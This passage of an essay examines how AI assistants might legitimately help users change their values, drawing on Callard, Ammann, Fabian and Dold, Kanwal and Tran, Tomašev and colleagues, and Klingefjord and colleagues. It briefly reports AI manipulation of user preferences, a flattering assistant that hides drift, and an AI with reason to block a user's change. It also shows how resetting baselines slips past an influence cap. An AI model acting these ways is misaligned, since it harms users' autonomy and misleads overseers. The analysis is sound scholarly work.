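None of the people in those experiments had asked a chatbot to change what they valued, but people often want help with that. Suppose Nadia finds classical music dull, suspects that she is missing something, and asks her AI assistant to help her come to love it. A father who keeps losing his temper over homework might ask for help becoming more patient. If an assistant had to leave its users' values as they would have been without it, it could not give Nadia or the father the help they asked for.

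The philosopher Agnes Callard calls what Nadia is doing *aspiration*. In Callard's 2018 book of that name, an aspirant works towards a value she cannot yet fully appreciate. Callard says that she acts on *proleptic* reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Nadia can't listen to Brahms for the reasons that move people who love Brahms, because she doesn't hear what they hear. But she isn't listening just to impress her colleagues, since then she would be satisfied with learning to fake it. In Elster's character planning, by contrast, an injured runner who works at enjoying swimming already understands her reason for changing.

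Nadia's earlier judgment can't settle whether the change is good, because she regards that judgment as defective. When a slow movement bores her, she takes her boredom as a sign that she has more to learn. For Callard, the standard comes from the person the aspirant is trying to become, but Nadia may not become that person. She might end up loving concerts for the champagne and the company. She would then judge the change favourably without having acquired the value she was trying to acquire. Someone judging the change therefore has to examine whether each step along the way continued what she had begun.

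An inkling can be vague enough, though, to fit almost any outcome. Alice's diet assistant could claim that she had always been looking for a more relaxed attitude to food. Nadia could guard against this by writing down at the start what she thinks she is missing.

### Three people who come to love jazz

Nora Ammann, a researcher who writes about AI and changing values, proposes judging how a change came about instead of whether its result is good. Her examples are three people who end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that jazz has something to offer, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz, but a recommendation algorithm keeps showing them videos about it, and within weeks they are obsessed.

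Ammann proposes that a change of values is more legitimate the more the person determined the process and the more able they remained to slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's change does well on both criteria and Elsa's does badly, even if she went to the first meeting freely. Finley's falls in between, because they could have closed the app, but they never set out to love jazz and the recommender may have exploited compulsive habits. Ammann offers this as a starting point and accepts that there will be grey areas.

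One reader replied that people take on new values whenever they join a new social group. At first they only act as if they hold the group's values, but eventually they come to hold them. Most people never choose this, and the reader thinks it is usually fine. If so, Finley's case is much more ordinary than Elsa's, and strictly requiring self-determination would cast doubt on much of everyone's character.

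The same reader doubted that consent could mark the boundary. Suppose someone is offered a pill that pays $1 million but makes them 1 per cent more like a mass murderer, and each pill makes the next more tempting. They could freely choose every pill and end up as a person they would have been horrified to become. This is slow drift again, except that the person agreed to each step.

Another reader objected that some good changes cannot safely be stopped halfway, much like crossing a hanging bridge. Ammann concedes that her test would forbid some changes that might be good, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, but she thinks giving up the test would risk much worse. For an AI assistant, the objection is weaker if the test applies to the assistant's influence rather than to the whole change in the person's life, because a new parent can stop taking the assistant's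 advice even though she can't undo having a child.

However, being able to stop does little to protect someone who no longer sees any reason to. Bob could still leave his recommender after it had turned him into a conspiracy theorist. The result of Ammann's test would have to depend on whether he could still recognise a good reason to leave.

### Preferences that have settled

Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, reject Paul and Sunstein's suggestion that a nudge is acceptable if people approve of it afterwards, because this could justify manipulating people who had no relevant preference beforehand. For example, smaller plates in a cafeteria may reduce waste without making customers less satisfied. But unless the customers already wanted smaller portions, the plates may just be changing what they consider a normal portion.

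Fabian and Dold argue that a nudge can be justified when it helps people overcome a bias that keeps them from satisfying their *agentic preferences*, though they accept other grounds for some nudges, such as pension defaults. People form agentic preferences by trying something, noticing how it feels and how others respond, and adjusting. Someone who hopes to be an astronaut might keep skipping the gym, not mind, and love her course in astrochemistry. She may conclude that a research job on Earth would suit her better. The paper lists seven signs that a preference is agentic:

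1. The person reached it through choice, feedback and reflection.
2. It serves a larger goal.
3. It fits into a coherent identity.
4. Satisfying it feels about as good as the person expected.
5. The person chooses it repeatedly.
6. The person chooses it without much deliberation.
7. The person needs little willpower to choose it.

A preference doesn't need all seven, but policymakers should hesitate to base a nudge on one that shows very few of them.

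In his first weeks of listening, Daniel's preference for jazz shows hardly any of the seven signs of a value. He has to force himself to pay attention, and the music keeps disappointing him. A year later, his preference may show all seven. The signs are therefore more useful for recognising a value someone already has than for deciding whether to help them acquire it. Nadia's assistant could appeal only to her larger wish to be someone who loves music, and she may not have held that wish for long.

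Elsa's preference could also pass after ten years in the cult. Jazz now serves her larger goals and fits her identity. She plays it every day without thinking, and it pleases her as much as she expects. She may even show the first sign, because she has had years of choices and feedback, although the feedback came from other members. If she listened only to win their approval, her need for willpower might reveal this. Finley would probably pass more easily, because every video provided a little feedback.

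Fabian and Dold argue that a nudge affects what people choose at the time but not their underlying agentic preferences. This is plausible for nudges in a cafeteria, but less so for an assistant that talks to Nadia every evening, because its encouragement is part of the feedback from which she forms her preferences.

They also suggest asking people beforehand. Gym members, for instance, might agree to have the stairs painted like piano keys once they learn that this would get them to climb more. Nadia has gone further by requesting the influence herself. But the gym members already know how much they value exercise, while Nadia can't yet tell what she is agreeing to value. Her request seems like enough reason to begin, but the assistant should ask again as she learns more.

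### Limits on the assistant's influence

Kanwal and Tran impose several limits at once. Their limits on inner conflict and on dissatisfaction at the end have already come up in Bob's case. A third, *bounded influence*, compares the person with a baseline:

gap at step *t* = distance between the preferences expected with the AI and those expected under the baseline

Each gap can be at most a cap δ, and the sum of the gaps can be at most a budget *B*. The baseline could be something other than inaction, such as a human tutor in education. With that baseline, Nadia's assistant could change her about as much as a good music teacher would.

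The fourth limit, *epistemic integrity*, covers factual beliefs that shape preferences:

expected error in the belief at the next step ≤ error in the belief now

The fifth limit, *empowerment under uncertainty*, is stated as a principle, without a formula. The less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should favour actions that preserve their ability to shape their own future. The table applies all five limits to the jazz lovers, supposing an AI system had influenced each of them.

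| Limit | Daniel, through his own effort | Elsa, through the cult | Finley, through the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little conflict between preferences | May fail while he struggles | May pass once she believes | Passes |
| Little dissatisfaction at the end | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Preferences stay near the baseline | Passes if the baseline is a teacher | Fails if the baseline is life outside the cult | Depends on when the comparison starts |
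| Beliefs become no less accurate | Passes | Fails only if the cult misleads her | Passes |
| Options stay open | Passes | Fails | Unclear |

The limit on inner conflict is awkward for aspirants, because they are trying to want something they don't yet want. Nadia, for example, would have less of this conflict if she gave up on Brahms.

As written, the limit on influence can also penalise a small, lasting change more than a large, brief one. Suppose the baseline is inaction, and Nadia's tastes move 1 unit away from it and stay there. Each step adds 1 to the sum, so she reaches a limit of 100 after 100 steps even if nobody influences her again. A system that pushed someone 5 units away for ten steps, and then let them recover, would add only 50. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit to restrict the speed of change, but it restricts only the distance from the baseline, so a system could reach it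 in a single step.

The rule can miss slow drift altogether. If Finley's tastes move 0.02 units a week and the cap is 1, the rule will stop the recommender after about a year. But if its developers reset the starting point to Finley's current tastes every four weeks, the gap will never exceed 0.08.

Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing people with how they would have developed anyway is not enough when that path involves addiction, violence or discrimination. In those cases, somebody has to decide which changes are improvements. Ammann's test can't settle that either, because it is designed to avoid the question.

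### An assistant that remembers too well

Too much caution would also fail Nadia. Carroll and colleagues showed that an AI serving someone's initial values can have a reason to block change. But even an assistant with no such reason could hold her back by recommending what she used to like.

We can use the model by Tomašev and colleagues to see how much this would delay her. In the model, α is how strongly the assistant pulls users towards its picture of them, and λ is how quickly it updates that picture. We let E, the values that suit the user's surroundings, stand for the taste Nadia is trying to acquire, and we leave out friends and random exploration. Nadia's own learning rate is 0.05, the model's default. The continuous version of the equations then gives these times.

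| Assistant | Steps until Nadia is nine-tenths of the way there |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Weak pull, slow updating (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1) | 98 |
| Strong pull, slow updating (α = 0.5, λ = 0.1) | 287 |
| Strong pull, fast updating (α = 0.5, λ = 0.8) | 75 |

She eventually reaches her target because it stays still, but she may never catch up if it moves. Tomašev and colleagues simulated populations of users, usually 1,000 users with 60 dimensions of value each, and subjected them to sudden changes in E. Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After one extreme shock, a population with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α at 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants.

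A stronger pull deepens the trust trap without giving users a warning. When E moves at a constant speed *v*, the distance between user and assistant settles at *v* ÷ λ, however strong the pull is. For the slow assistant in the earlier example, with *v* = 1, λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.5, raising the pull α from 0.2 to 0.6 increases the user's lag behind E from 6 to 14, but the assistant stays 10 behind the user. A flattering assistant makes this worse by hiding part of that distance.

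Society can slow down as well. In one version of the model, institutions adjust to what people already value, at a rate κ, so E itself moves more slowly:

speed of E = outside pressure for change ÷ (1 + (κ ÷ *w*) × (1 + α ÷ λ))

Here *w* is the rate at which people learn from experience. If κ equals *w*, E moves at half the speed of the outside pressure when there are no assistants, and at a quarter of that speed when α is twice λ.

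The proposed remedy is *adaptive alignment*, in which the assistant reduces its pull and updates faster when the user is far from E. It therefore needs an estimate of E. Nadia can tell her assistant roughly what she is aiming for, but a whole society can't, and whoever estimates E for a society decides how its people should change. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their model cannot distinguish healthy adaptation from harmful drift. If a country were abandoning human rights, for example, an assistant that held people to their old values might protect those rights.

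Measuring progress can also interfere with acquiring a value. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that explicit measures narrow what people notice. Students who watch their grades may stop noticing whether they are curious. If Nadia's assistant counted the hours she listened, she might learn to care about her total.

### Voting on which value is wiser

A test of process can't determine whether the new value is better than the old one. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose letting people judge this, one comparison at a time. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics, and had a chatbot built on GPT-4 interview them about how an AI should answer difficult questions. One question came from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework.

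The researchers define a value as a criterion people use in choosing that is not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and intimate, but only intimacy is a value in this sense. When participants offered slogans, the chatbot asked what they would pay attention to in making such a choice.

A person considers one value *wiser* than another in a given context if, after learning to choose by it, they no longer need the other one there. The wiser value might clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it against something else. For example, a father dealing with his son's homework might first look for ways to make the boy obey, and later look for what makes the homework hard. If he only wanted obedience so that the boy would learn, he no longer needs the first value.

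GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people moving from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result was a *moral graph* with 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, which carries support from one value to the next along the arrows. Participants also saw the position of their own value, next to one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, and 89 per cent thought it fair.

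Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to build such structures into AI systems and institutions. An assistant whose user asked for help with "healthy living" might learn that she cares about feeling lively and enjoying exercise, so it might stop optimising her test results. A more ambitious assistant would help its users develop their moral views. In government, AI representatives could use a moral graph to negotiate for citizens faster than the citizens could vote.

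This would suit the impatient father better than Nadia. Klingefjord and colleagues deliberately exclude changes in which someone decides that something fundamentally different is important. Loving Brahms may not correct or complete anything Nadia valued before, in which case the graph has no arrow from her old values to the new one. The graph also leaves out how people came to hold their values, so it would treat Elsa's love of jazz exactly like Daniel's.

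### Who can judge a gain in wisdom

The definition of wisdom relies on the person's view after the change, when they no longer need the old value. Bob could say the same of his conversion, since he no longer needs to weigh what the newspapers report. He might add that conspiracy theories showed him what being sceptical was really about. People who have adopted a new value know it best, but adopting it may also have given them the standard by which they approve of it.

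The experiment partly avoids this problem because participants could vote on a change without having gone through it. But they had to rely on stories that GPT-4 had written to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway the voters. They suggest eventually using real accounts from people's conversations with chatbots, but those would come from people who had already changed, so the original problem would return.

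Researchers could write every story in both directions, as with the opposite arguments about Marta's marsh, and give each version to different voters. If most voters thought the father became wiser by giving up obedience for understanding, and most thought another father became wiser by giving up understanding for obedience, their votes would be weak evidence of which value was wiser.

The 89 per cent who thought their value's position fair did not necessarily endorse the values ranked above it. They may have thought the process was fair and still believed their own value should have ranked higher. Klingefjord and colleagues interpret the result as endorsement, and hope that humans could check moral progress proposed by a superintelligent AI in the same way. Edelman and colleagues are more cautious, and leave open the question of how to tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation.

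Experience did seem to matter. Another question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. In 60 of the interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered one themselves, and the value they expressed most often, in 22 per cent of those interviews, was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. It would be useful to separate the women who had an abortion from those who decided against one. Each group may have become attached to its choice, but if both arrived at the same value, attachment would be a poor explanation for it.

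People who have tried a new value and gone back know life with and without it, but they aren't neutral judges either. The colostomy ratings suggested that people who have known both conditions still tend to favour the one they are in. Someone who gave up classical music after a year, for example, has a motive to think she missed little.

Nadia's assistant could let her hear from both groups and ask each about the other side of the case. A devoted concertgoer might admit that the hobby took up most of her free evenings. Someone who gave up might say that she did begin to hear something in the slow movements, and misses it. This testimony deserves extra weight because it goes against what the speaker has come to prefer.
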